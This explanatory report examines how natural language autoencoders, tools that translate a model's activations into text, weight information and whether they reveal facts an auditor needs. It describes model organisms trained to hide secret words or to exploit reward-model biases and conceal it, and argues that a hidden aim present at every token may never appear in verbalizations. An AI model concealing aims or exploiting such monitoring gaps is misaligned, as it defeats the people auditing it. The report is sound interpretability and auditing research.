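# How reconstruction-trained activation verbalizers weight information, and whether they surface the facts an audit needs

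## What activation verbalizers are and what an audit asks of them

An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another language model's internal state in ordinary sentences. Researchers build these tools because a model's internal state can contain information that its output leaves out, and people who check models for safety often want that information. This report covers the kind known since May 2026 as the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA is trained mainly by rewarding each description according to how well a second model can rebuild the original internal state from it, and this reward doesn't measure whether the description includes what a safety check needs.

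Researchers have trained copies of several open models to play a version of Taboo in which the copy hints at a secret word, such as "moon", but never writes it. To find the word, an auditor can apply a verbalizer to the copy's internal state at some position in a conversation. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this at every position of such conversations for twelve copies with the secret words moon, ship or snow. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, so an auditor who picks one position at random will most likely get a description without it.

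Such paragraphs typically name the type of document, quote and interpret nearby text, and comment on the current word and what may follow. Torrielli and colleagues give one example from a film review, not a Taboo conversation. It describes a "quiz or interview format", quotes the fragment "provide a mix of smiles and", and predicts "tears" as the next word. The prediction is sensible, but a Taboo auditor who receives a paragraph like this learns the text's genre and last word, which they could already see.

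### From activation to text and back

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It computes each prediction in dozens of successive stages called layers. At each layer, the model produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is usually several thousand numbers long. In these models, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so activations in the opening instructions cannot reflect anything the user writes later. The activation at the end of a question can carry information about the whole question.

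*J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face site, describes how a concept behaves roughly like a direction in the space of activations in many experiments. Adding the right vector strengthens the concept, and removing it suppresses the concept. But the numbers in an activation are unlabeled, and a single activation mixes information about the topic, the grammar, the likely next word and perhaps a secret.

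An NLA turns this mixture into text with two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model, the model under study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls the first one the activation verbalizer (AV). It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, with no transcript or question, and writes a short text called the verbalization. The second model, the activation reconstructor (AR), is cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the verbalization and outputs a vector, its estimate of the original activation. Training begins with a warm start, in which the models undergo supervised training on summaries written by another model. The two are then trained together to make the AR's estimate closely match the original activation.

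Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are named after an older kind of network, the autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an autoencoder as a network that compresses its input into a restricted code and rebuilds the input from that code. In an NLA, the code is English.

Researchers measure the quality of the round trip as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

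FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction from the text is no better than a constant guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of what the constant guess would leave. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

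FVE compares vectors, so it doesn't directly measure how many sentences in a verbalization are true or which information from the activation was preserved. Šekrst and Geld point out that a successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. A verbalization can therefore score well even if it contains confabulations, which are fluent but false claims. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a verbalization of a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

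### Where the method came from

Several people arrived at the idea independently. In 2023 Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt wrote an unpublished proposal for a similar architecture, which they called a "Consistency Lens". It is known mainly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit it in their acknowledgements.

Slava Chalnev built a working version independently, at about the same time as the Anthropic team. His paper, *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, borrows a principle from translation, that a sentence translated into another language and back should return roughly unchanged. He trained his pair of models on activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, first with supervision on some 50,000 examples and then with 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning. He wrote that the outputs were "usually guesses about the context surrounding the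 activation". In one example, the description kept the structure of the event but changed the particulars, so that Alice giving apples to Bob became Sarah giving away marbles.

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the paper that gave the method its current name. Kit Fraser-Taliente had invented that version of the method while in the company's fellowship programme. The team trained NLAs on three Claude models and released code and trained NLAs for four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each NLA reads one fixed layer, about two thirds of the way through its model.

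Much of the later outside work uses this release. Torrielli and colleagues used all four NLAs, as did Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. Agreement between such studies is weaker evidence than it looks because they share the same verbalizers and their quirks. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained their own verbalizers on Qwen3-8B, though they followed the Anthropic recipe for their baseline.

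### Verbalizers and the neighbouring tools

Three other tools also read activations, and each differs from an NLA in one main respect:

- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also learns by reconstruction, but it splits an activation into a few entries from a learned dictionary, and a person or a model must then work out what each entry means.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property, chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense.
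- An activation oracle is a language model trained with supervision to answer questions about an activation, so the user has to supply the question.

For an auditor, the most important difference is that the auditor picks the subject when using a probe or an oracle, while an NLA's subject depends on what the AV learned to write. This helps when nobody knows what to ask. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the verbalizations referred to that language well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to the same observation. They also argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer, because a question about Russian gives the oracle something plausible to guess.

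This advantage disappears when the auditor already knows what to ask. Chalnev gave his target model arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. For two-digit answers, a linear probe recovered the first digit from the activation every time, but the descriptions contained that digit in 52% of cases and the full answer in none of the 50.

### What an audit needs

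Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, defines auditing as investigating whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The auditor often starts with a puzzling transcript and a vague hypothesis. Researchers have no known answer to check against for an ordinary model, so they test their tools on model organisms. These are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden trait, and the Taboo copies are simple examples.

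Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a more demanding model organism, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to discover the single motive behind all these behaviors, which is to exploit known errors in the reward models, rather than just list the behaviors.

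That motive is an audit-relevant fact, meaning that the auditor needs it regardless of how much of the activation it takes up. An auditor can learn such a fact from a verbalization only if the fact is present at the layer and token where the NLA reads, the AV puts it into words, the words are true, and the auditor notices them among everything else in the paragraph. The choice of layer alone can determine whether the verbalization includes the fact. On the Haiku variant, an NLA just before the model's midpoint produced terms for reward-model bias, while NLAs at two thirds of the depth produced only mentions of individual biases.

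An auditor working with a long transcript also reads verbalizations for only a sample of its tokens. The open NLAs generate about 130 tokens per activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to verbalize every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. If the sample contains nothing of interest, the auditor cannot tell from the verbalizations alone whether the fact was absent from the model, absent from the sampled positions, or present there but left out of the verbalizations.

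### Three kinds of fact

How much we can trust a verbalization depends on what kind of fact it states. One case in the Anthropic paper includes all three kinds. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict.

- Text facts are those that the input settles by itself. The tool returned 492, and anyone can check this in the transcript.
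- Encoded facts are present in the activation although the text does not settle them. An example is that the model had worked out 491 internally before the tool replied.
- Causal facts concern why the model acted as it did, or what it would have done otherwise. An example is that the model reported 491 because it relied on its earlier calculation, and not because of a plan to deceive the user.

Text facts are the easiest to verify, so figures on the accuracy of verbalizations mostly concern them. These figures are useful for showing how often verbalizations contain fabrications, but the text facts themselves are of little use to an auditor who has the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests they used to track their NLAs during training.

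Encoded facts are closer to what an auditor wants, but a correct verbalization does not by itself prove that the fact was in the activation, because the verbalizer may have inferred it. Anthropic's introduction to activation oracles gives the example of a target model that has encoded several properties of a user but has not combined them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target model's. Chalnev raises the same worry about verbalizers, which can sometimes guess the preceding text from the activation and then draw inferences from that text.

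The Taboo copies avoid this problem. Torrielli and colleagues gave copies of the same base model identical prompts that contained none of the three secret words. At those positions, the verbalizations contained the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Guessing from identical text cannot produce a different answer for each copy, so the word must have come from the activation. However, the secret is artificial because researchers trained it into the model.

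Bazzani and Mossing ran a more natural test, using blog posts, old prose and English essays to test for the blogger's age, the period of the prose and the essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B identified these more accurately from verbalizations of its own activations than from the documents, under almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the documents alone. The clues were therefore in the text, even though Qwen3-8B's results on their own look like knowledge that the model has but does not report. An auditor with access to a stronger model could have skipped the verbalizer. Whether a fact counts as encoded or as a text fact can thus depend on how well the auditor's best available reader can infer it from the text.

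Causal facts need a different kind of evidence, because they involve runs of the model that never took place. Bazzani and Mossing show the difference with two tests that look almost the same. In the earlier test, from the Anthropic paper, a black square marks an option in each of about 30 multiple-choice questions, and the verbalization has to report whether the marked options are correct, which is a text fact. In Bazzani and Mossing's own test, the square marks the correct option 30 times and then a wrong one. Qwen3-8B answers the last question wrongly, and the verbalization has to report whether the square caused the error.

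To find out whether the misleading square had influenced the model, they ran the model again without it. The square had influenced the model if it now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. The activation at the square comes from the first run only, and Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. A verbalization can correctly describe the square as marking a wrong option without showing whether the square changed the answer.

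## How the reconstruction reward values a piece of information

After the warm start, an NLA's training rewards a verbalization only for how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. Mentioning a fact therefore raises the reward only to the extent that it reduces the reconstruction error, and for some facts that an auditor would care about, that reduction is close to zero.

### One training step

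Each step begins with ordinary text. The target model reads it, and the training program records the activation at one token, always at the same layer, and rescales it to length 1. About 95% of the text for the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, the general text on which language models first train. For the open NLAs, chat data supplied half of the activations during reinforcement learning. The rest of the step, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, runs as follows:

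1. The program multiplies the activation by a fixed constant and inserts it into the AV's prompt in place of a token embedding, the vector that represents a token at a model's input.
2. The AV writes several descriptions of this one activation, drawing each token at random according to its own predicted probabilities.
3. The AR reads each description and outputs an estimate of the activation, which the program also rescales to length 1.
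4. The program computes the squared distance between each estimate and the original activation. This is the reconstruction error.
5. The AR's weights move slightly in the direction that reduces the error, as in ordinary regression.
6. The AV's weights move so that the descriptions with the smaller errors become more likely.

The constant makes the inserted vector much longer than a typical embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the AV's early layers almost unchanged and so reaches the deeper layers that can interpret it. They suggest a constant near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, and they found the AV is sensitive to this choice.

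Šekrst and Geld explain that the AR's internal state after reading a description and the state of a model reading the original text lie in different regions of the same vector space. The AR therefore ends with an affine map, which multiplies its state by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. The added vector is the same for every description, so it can supply whatever all activations have in common.

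Regression can't train the AV, because the AV's weights affect the error only through the words it samples. The open NLAs used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that compares each description with the others for the same activation. If eight descriptions leave errors between 0.14 and 0.20, GRPO makes those near 0.14 more likely and those near 0.20 less likely. Bazzani and Mossing sampled eight descriptions for each of 256 activations per step, while Chalnev, in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, sampled four per activation.

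The reconstruction error doesn't require readable English, so a penalty keeps the AV near the style of its warm start. The penalty grows as the AV's next-token probabilities move away from those it had just after the warm start, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Bazzani and Mossing gave it a weight of 0.01. The AV will therefore change what it mentions only if the gain in reconstruction outweighs the added penalty.

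The Anthropic team also applied a logarithm to the AV's reward, originally to dampen the effect of rare, extremely long activations in Gemma-3-27B. Rescaling every activation to length 1 later removed that problem. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training converged more slowly, but the verbalizations were substantially better written at the same FVE. The logarithm doesn't change how two descriptions of the same activation rank, so the calculations here use the plain error.

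### The loss and the score

In symbols, training minimizes the loss

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

where h is the rescaled activation, z is a description that the AV sampled for it, AR(z) is the reconstruction, and E stands for the average over activations and descriptions. In the same symbols, the FVE is 1 − L ÷ E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ], where the constant guess h̄ is the mean activation.

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance depends only on the angle between them. Expanding the square gives 1 + 1 minus twice their dot product, and the dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle, so

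error = 2(1 − cosine)

The error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 2 for a perpendicular vector and 4 for a vector in the opposite direction. Blasi Núñez and colleagues write the reward as the negative of this error, so the reward ranges from −4 to 0.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out that the length of the reconstruction does not affect this score. The score also involves only one target, so training never tests whether the same description would also fit a different activation.

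For unit vectors, the error of the constant guess equals 1 minus the squared length of the mean activation. If that error is 0.5, an FVE of 0.7 corresponds to an average error of 0.15, or a cosine of about 0.93. A typical warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

FVE values are comparable only if they use the same constant guess as the baseline. The model card *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, which accompanies an independent implementation for a Gemma 4 model, states that its FVE values would be about 10 percentage points higher with another baseline.

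### What mentioning one fact is worth

The following simplified calculation is illustrative and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose a fact is true of a fraction p of all activations. When it is true, it adds a component of length a to the activation, in a direction that nothing else uses. The whole activation has length 1, so a² is the fact's share of the squared length.

If the description gives no clue to whether the fact is true, the AR's best guess is the average component, which has length pa. Where the fact is true, this guess leaves an error of (a − pa)², or (1 − p)²a². Where it is false, the error is (pa)². Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the average error:

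p(1 − p)²a² + (1 − p)p²a² = p(1 − p)a²

If the description reveals whether the fact is true, the AR can include the whole component or leave it out, which removes this error. Revealing the fact is therefore worth p(1 − p)a² on average. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate how much that worth can differ between two facts.

| Fact | p | a² | Worth where the fact is true | Average worth |
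|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text has a formal register | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The text contains a certain rare keyword | 0.001 | 0.01 | about 0.01 | about 0.00001 |
| A fact that is true of every activation | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

When a text contains the keyword, naming it adds as much to the reconstruction reward as naming the register. But only one text in a thousand contains the keyword, so averaged over training, naming it adds a thousandth as much.

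The average matters because the AV improves only on cases that appear in training. Bazzani and Mossing's baseline run had 500 steps of 256 activations each, or 128,000 activations. A keyword with p = 0.001 would be present in about 128 of them. If the untrained AV mentions the keyword in 1% of its descriptions when it is present, only about 8% of those groups of eight descriptions, or roughly ten in the entire run, would contain a mention for GRPO to reward. Even in those ten, other differences between the eight descriptions could obscure the gain of 0.01. For register, GRPO can compare descriptions that mention it with descriptions that omit it at almost every activation, provided that the AV produces both.

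If the constant guess leaves an error of 0.5, an AV that never names the keyword loses 0.00002 of FVE. The model card for the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, lists an FVE of 0.752 on the training data. Omitting a keyword like this one from every verbalization would not visibly change such a figure.

However, the calculation assumes the AV must learn each fact separately, which is too pessimistic for individually rare facts that belong to a common type. Any particular unusual word is rare, but many texts contain at least one. Quoting unusual words can therefore raise the reward often enough for the AV to learn to do it, and it then also quotes words it never saw in training. For example, the released NLAs produced the secret words of the Taboo copies, even though they had trained only on the original models.

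A general habit is less likely to cover a concealed motive, because the AV rarely has to describe anything similar when it trains on ordinary web text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA for the Haiku variant still described the hidden motive, although its training text included none of the documents about the invented Oxford study. That NLA had started as a copy of the variant, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. An NLA that starts from a different model might not do as well.

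The last row of the table is worrying for audits. If a model pursues a hidden aim at every token, and this puts the same component in every activation, the AR of an NLA trained on that model can supply the component through the constant vector in its affine map. Mentioning the aim would then add nothing to the reward, however serious the aim was.

A real trait is probably less uniform. On the Haiku variant, references to reward-model bias were most frequent at the token that introduces the assistant's reply. This pattern suggests that the underlying component also varies from token to token, and if it does, mentioning it can reduce the reconstruction error. The case is different for an NLA trained on the model before it acquired the trait, because its AR never learned to supply the component.

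### Importance is not part of the formula

In this model, a fact's value depends on the size of its component and on how much the fact varies. It does not depend on how important the fact is to an auditor or how it affects what the target model goes on to write.

Simpler reconstruction methods have the same property. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses data by keeping only a few directions. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a mathematical primer, explains that keeping the directions along which the data varies most minimizes the squared reconstruction error. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) considers a coordinate that varies widely because of noise. Preserving the noise can substantially reduce the reconstruction error, even though it carries no information about the structure that the coordinates share. An NLA is far more flexible than PCA,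 so these results support the reasoning only by analogy.

Evidence from SAEs comes closer, because they also reconstruct the activations of language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed each activation's component along the direction of greatest variance, trained the SAE on what remained, and then added the component back. The SAEs reconstructed the remaining content better as a result. Each SAE could use 64 dictionary entries per token, so part of the improvement might have come from freeing one entry. But with the removed component counted as one of the 64, between 68% and 80% of the improvement remained on three models, and 99.4% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The dominant direction had evidently taken up much more of the SAE's capacity than one entry. The language model relies on this direction to control attention, but it interfered with reconstructing the remaining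 content.

Denamganaï proposes a similar principle for NLAs, though he hasn't proved it. It concerns the information in a verbalization that distinguishes a true account of an activation from a false one. He conjectures that in an optimally trained NLA, the relevant content's contribution to the reconstruction error limits the amount of this information. If the content contributes nothing, the verbalization need not contain any.

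A component of the activation can be small and still determine the next token. This may be why Chalnev's descriptions of arithmetic problems often lacked the first digit of the answer, even though a linear probe recovered it every time. But he didn't measure how much of the activation the digit took up, and an undertrained verbalizer would produce the same result.

The reward does not depend on a fact's importance or on whether the target model conceals it, so an AV gains nothing by omitting what the target model hides in its replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the AV may report honestly even where the target model would not, because training encourages the AV to encode the activation comprehensively. In the simplified model, a concealed fact adds as much reward as an openly stated one with the same size and variation. This gives an auditor a reason to prefer a verbalization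 to the target model's own account, but it does not help with a concealed fact whose component is small.

### Competition for a limited number of tokens

With unlimited space, an AV could mention every fact that helped reconstruction at all, or even copy out the whole input. The AR starts as a copy of the target model's layers, so it could recompute much of the activation from the copied input without any interpretation in the text. Anthropic limited its NLAs' verbalizations to fewer than 500 tokens and included activations from longer contexts in training, so the AV could not copy those contexts in full. Bazzani and Mossing allowed 150 tokens for contexts of up to 300.

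Under a limit like this, the reward favors the facts that reduce the error most per token. In the example above, the word "formal" reduces the average error by 0.01. Suppose that a 15-token sentence saying that the model suspects it is being tested also reduces the error by 0.01. Fifteen one-word labels, each as useful as "formal", would reduce the error fifteen times as much in the same space.

Such labels eventually add little because facts overlap. Once a description contains "court judgment", the AR can infer with near certainty that the text is formal. If it assigns that a 98% probability, adding the word "formal" is worth only 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.04, or about 0.0008, less than a tenth of its earlier value. This leaves room for less obvious content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that when tokens are limited, describing aspects of the model's internal processing may be more useful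 for reconstruction than quoting the context.

But overlap can also keep a fact that an auditor needs out of the description. Suppose the target model has inferred from several clues that a user is Irish, and the description quotes those clues. The AR may well draw the same conclusion, since it consists of the same kind of layers, and include the corresponding component in its reconstruction. Writing "the user is Irish" would then add little to the reward, although it would save the auditor from making the inference.

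To test how well quotation alone supports reconstruction, Bazzani and Mossing trained an AR to rebuild activations from the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a verbalization. It reached an FVE of 0.64. Their NLA whose AV receives the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8. Its verbalizations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for their baseline.

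A dozen recent words are therefore enough to recover most of what that NLA reconstructs. Information the target model has retained from earlier in the text can only help reconstruct what those words leave unexplained. Bazzani and Mossing saw no clear harm from the longer quotations in their evaluations, so a verbalization can apparently quote at length and still have room for other information. But they suspect that some useful facts fade from verbalizations late in training because of competition for space.

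### Two experiments with Carthage

If content that never varies does not increase the reconstruction reward, training should not favor keeping it. Researchers tested this with Anthropic's released code and Qwen2.5-7B. They added content to the Claude-written summaries used for the warm start, then observed what happened to it during reinforcement learning.

In their first experiment, they ended every summary with a line adapted from the Roman senator Cato, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the AV reliably added this sentence to its descriptions. The sentence disappeared from all of them in fewer than 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the run.

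A sentence that appears in every description gives the AR no information about the particular activation, so the simplified model is right to value it at zero. That alone doesn't explain why training removed the sentence, because the KL penalty in Anthropic's recipe favours keeping it by pulling the AV towards the way it wrote just after the warm start. Keeping the sentence must therefore have reduced the reconstruction reward by more than the KL penalty for dropping it. It probably did so by taking space from more useful words, although it may also have made the descriptions harder for the AR to use.

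The second experiment made the unwanted content harder to separate from the rest. Claude worked admiration for Carthage into the summaries through metaphors about each text's features, which varied with the text and so carried some information. Carthage still appeared in 9% of the descriptions after 100 iterations and in 0.6% after 200. When the run ended after 780 iterations, there were 2 mentions in 1,000 descriptions. Neither expressed admiration, and one referred to Carthage College.

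The researchers think the metaphors disappeared because plain wording conveys the same features in fewer tokens, which fits the idea that pieces of information compete on their worth per token. It also fits that the metaphors disappeared more slowly than the fixed sentence, since only the metaphors were worth anything. But a simpler possible reason for the difference in speed is that dropping one final sentence is easier for an AV than rephrasing its descriptions throughout.

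These results are reassuring about irrelevant opinions that enter through the warm start, at least on one small model with a fifth of the documents that Anthropic's configuration uses. They are less reassuring about permanent traits, because the reconstruction error cannot distinguish an irrelevant sentence that appears in every description from a true one. If a hidden aim affected every activation of the target model equally, a correct statement of that aim could disappear in the same way. Neither experiment varied how often a fact occurs in the input, so the low value of a rare keyword is still only a prediction of the simplified model.

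## What the starting examples teach the verbalizer to mention

Reinforcement learning removed the Carthage lines because they did not help reconstruction. Most of what the warm start teaches is not as obviously useless, and much of it remains after training. The verbalizer's familiar pattern of genre, quotation and last token closely follows the researchers' instructions for the starting examples.

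### Why an NLA needs starting examples

The AV starts as a copy of the target model, so it has only received token embeddings at its input. When it receives an activation from a deep layer instead, it writes nonsense, and reinforcement learning would have only nonsense to select from without a warm start. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the warm start in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE, the measure used in training, rose.

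The warm start lets training begin with an AV that already writes readable text. To build the starting examples, the researchers cut texts off at random points and recorded the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 summarized each text up to the cut. The researchers then trained the AV to produce the summary from the activation and the AR to produce the activation from the summary.

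Claude sees only the text, not the activation, and guesses what another model might be doing with that text, so its summary can include an encoded fact only if Claude happens to infer it. A secret that exists only in the target model's weights, like the word in a Taboo copy, could appear in a summary only by coincidence.

### The instructions for the summaries

Claude's instructions were to list the four or five features that matter most when a language model predicts how a text continues, starting with the most important. Each feature was to take about 5 to 15 words and could include examples from the text. The last feature had to describe the very end of the text, including its role and what it implied about the next words.

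The researchers also gave Claude a list of ten kinds of feature as inspiration. The list includes unclosed parentheses, missing list items, formal register, genre, repeated phrasing and hedging. It omits what the model believes about the user, whether it suspects a test, and what it is trying to achieve. Claude was free to go beyond the list, but it had little reason to raise these subjects for ordinary web text.

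One sample text describes a political purge in sixteenth-century Korea and breaks off inside a title, at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary makes five points:

- The title needs completing, because it appears in full earlier in the text.
- The narrative is moving on to the next day's cabinet meeting.
- The style is that of a formal chronicle.
- Earlier headings quote speech, so the account of the meeting may do so too.
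- The word "Jos" must be completed before the sentence can continue.

An auditor with the transcript could have written all five, and the first and last are nearly the same point.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness". They asked Claude to imagine a model's internal processing, rather than just summarize the text, so that the AV would start close to its eventual task. They expected this to introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. To limit these biases, they used mostly pretraining text, which has no assistant character whose thoughts Claude might guess wrongly.

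Because of that precaution, the starting examples contain little about an assistant's beliefs and motives, which auditors often want to read about. The precaution may still be the safer choice, since an AV trained on Claude's guesses about motives could learn to repeat those guesses.

### Habits that survive training

For the open models, the prompt requested only two or three features. One researcher later used the released Gemma-3-12B NLA to generate 40,000 verbalizations, half from pretraining text and half from chats. Almost all the verbalizations the researcher read had three parts that closely match the instructions.

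| Instruction to Claude | Habit in the Gemma verbalizations |
|---|---|
| Consider genre, register and structure | Open with a label such as "Literary narrative pattern" |
| Include examples from the text | Quote a phrase and interpret it |
| End with the last token and what may follow | Close with a sentence such as "Final token "problematic" ends a clause", then list likely continuations |

About 80% of the chat verbalizations began with the word "Structured", compared with 7% of the others. This opening helps distinguish chats from other text but does little to distinguish one chat from another.

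Bazzani and Mossing found the same pattern on Qwen3-8B with summaries by a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It described the two or three features most useful for predicting the next token at five positions in each of 100,000 documents. One of their test texts announces an event by a Korean language program, mentions Cornell gift cards and ends with "raise awareness of". After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, the verbalization still described a presentation about Korean language and culture and ended with "the awareness of". But it placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago and quoted sentences that aren't in the text.

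The pattern may persist because naming the genre and the last token increases the reward. Or much of the pattern may have almost no effect on the reward, and persist because changing it would increase the KL penalty. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing the starting examples and keeping the rest of training the same.

### Starting from false summaries

The researchers who ran the Carthage experiments did this with deliberately false summaries, again using Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 documents. They told Claude to identify the important features of each text, as usual, but then to write entirely false nonsense related to those features.

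One text advertised a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, and broke off after the word "wheat". Claude's summary traced the craft to fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages, invented a list of materials and predicted "barley" as the next word. Claude did not manage to falsify everything. It almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, and some summaries contained other true statements.

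At first, the false summaries were much less useful for reconstruction. After supervised training, the AR reached an FVE of 0.33 with the false summaries and 0.61 with Claude's ordinary ones. (The 0.61 is above the usual warm-start range of 0.3 to 0.4 because the AR was reading Claude's summaries, not the AV's imitations of them.) The AV learned to imitate both kinds almost equally well, with a training loss of 1.43 for the false summaries and 1.39 for the ordinary ones. The researchers could not explain why the losses were so close.

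Reinforcement learning then closed almost the entire gap in FVE. To test whether the AV had stopped making things up, the researchers ran both NLAs on 1,000 texts from outside the training data. Claude Opus 4.8 split each verbalization into claims and scored each claim against the text, giving generous partial credit. The researchers called a claim that was true of the text only "plausible", because it could still misdescribe the model's computation.

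| | Ordinary summaries (control) | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning made the NLA with the false start more truthful by less than one percentage point and the control less truthful by about 13 points. The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, yet the control's claims were plausible about eleven times as often. The control's accuracy therefore came mostly from its starting examples, and training for reconstruction removed almost two thirds of it.

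The verbalizations look more alike than these figures suggest. For a text about strength training that stopped partway through "exercise", both NLAs described something related to exercise and correctly quoted the fragment "exer". The control called the text rehabilitation marketing, which is partly right, while the other NLA called it a book. Nearly all the other details in both verbalizations were invented.

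The absolute percentages depend on one judge model and one small target model. Claims from the Claude NLAs are more accurate, and their accuracy stayed roughly flat during training, so the control's steep decline may not happen in larger systems. The comparison between the two Qwen NLAs is more reliable because the same judge scored both with the same instructions.

### The final paragraph carries most of the reconstruction

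Surprisingly, text can be used to rebuild an activation even if more than 99% of its claims are false. A few true words may be enough, especially the last token, which Claude quoted correctly even when it falsified the rest.

The researcher who studied the Gemma verbalizations had already found evidence for this by removing paragraphs before passing the text to the AR. Removing the first two paragraphs increased the reconstruction error only modestly, while removing the final paragraph, which describes the last token, increased it much more. Replacing a paragraph with one from a random verbalization was consistently worse than removing it.

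The removal test may exaggerate the difference, because the AR had trained on complete verbalizations and may handle incomplete ones badly. The Carthage researchers avoided this by training a new NLA from the start on only the last paragraph of each of Claude's summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after just 540 iterations of reinforcement learning, versus 0.70 for the control. On this model, the paragraphs on genre and context therefore added at most about 0.03 to FVE.

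If the first two paragraphs contribute so little to reconstruction, errors in them may lower the reward only slightly, so an auditor can't count on the reward to keep them accurate. The final paragraph can still be informative, because it also describes what the model may write next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, its verbalization suggested that the line would end in "rabbit", which the first line doesn't mention.

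The last token probably matters so much because it shapes the activation at its own position. In the Gemma data, activations were easy to reconstruct at complete words and hard to reconstruct at spaces and punctuation marks. A model that has just read "rhythmic" is probably representing something about rhythm, but a space can follow almost anything. The earlier paragraphs may therefore matter more at spaces, punctuation marks and the markers that divide a conversation into turns. That would help audits, since references to reward-model bias in the Haiku variant were most frequent at a turn marker.

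Verbalizations also focus on the end of the text when they are made very short. Another researcher trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and subtracted a small penalty from the AV's reward for every token it wrote. With the mildest penalty, verbalizations became 28% shorter and the FVE barely changed, so some of their usual length must be habit or loose wording. With the harshest penalty, the AV usually wrote only a few words repeating the end of the text, or just the last token. The researcher had accidentally left the AR untrained during reinforcement learning in these runs, but corrected runs with two of the penalties gave similar results.

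However, in an exploratory analysis of grade-school math problems, the first sentence of a verbalization mattered most for reconstruction. The final paragraph may therefore not matter most for every kind of text.

### False claims can still carry information

Alternatively, the FVE may be high because the false claims vary predictably with the text. For example, if an AV mentions Portuguese fishing villages whenever a text is about Latin American crafts, the AR can learn to reconstruct an activation about Latin American crafts from that claim, even though it is false every time.

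Denamganaï analyzes NLAs as signaling games, in which a speaker and a listener earn a reward for coordinating. He draws on David Lewis's view that a signal means only what the pair has settled on. An AV and an AR that train only with each other could settle on meanings that differ from those of ordinary English.

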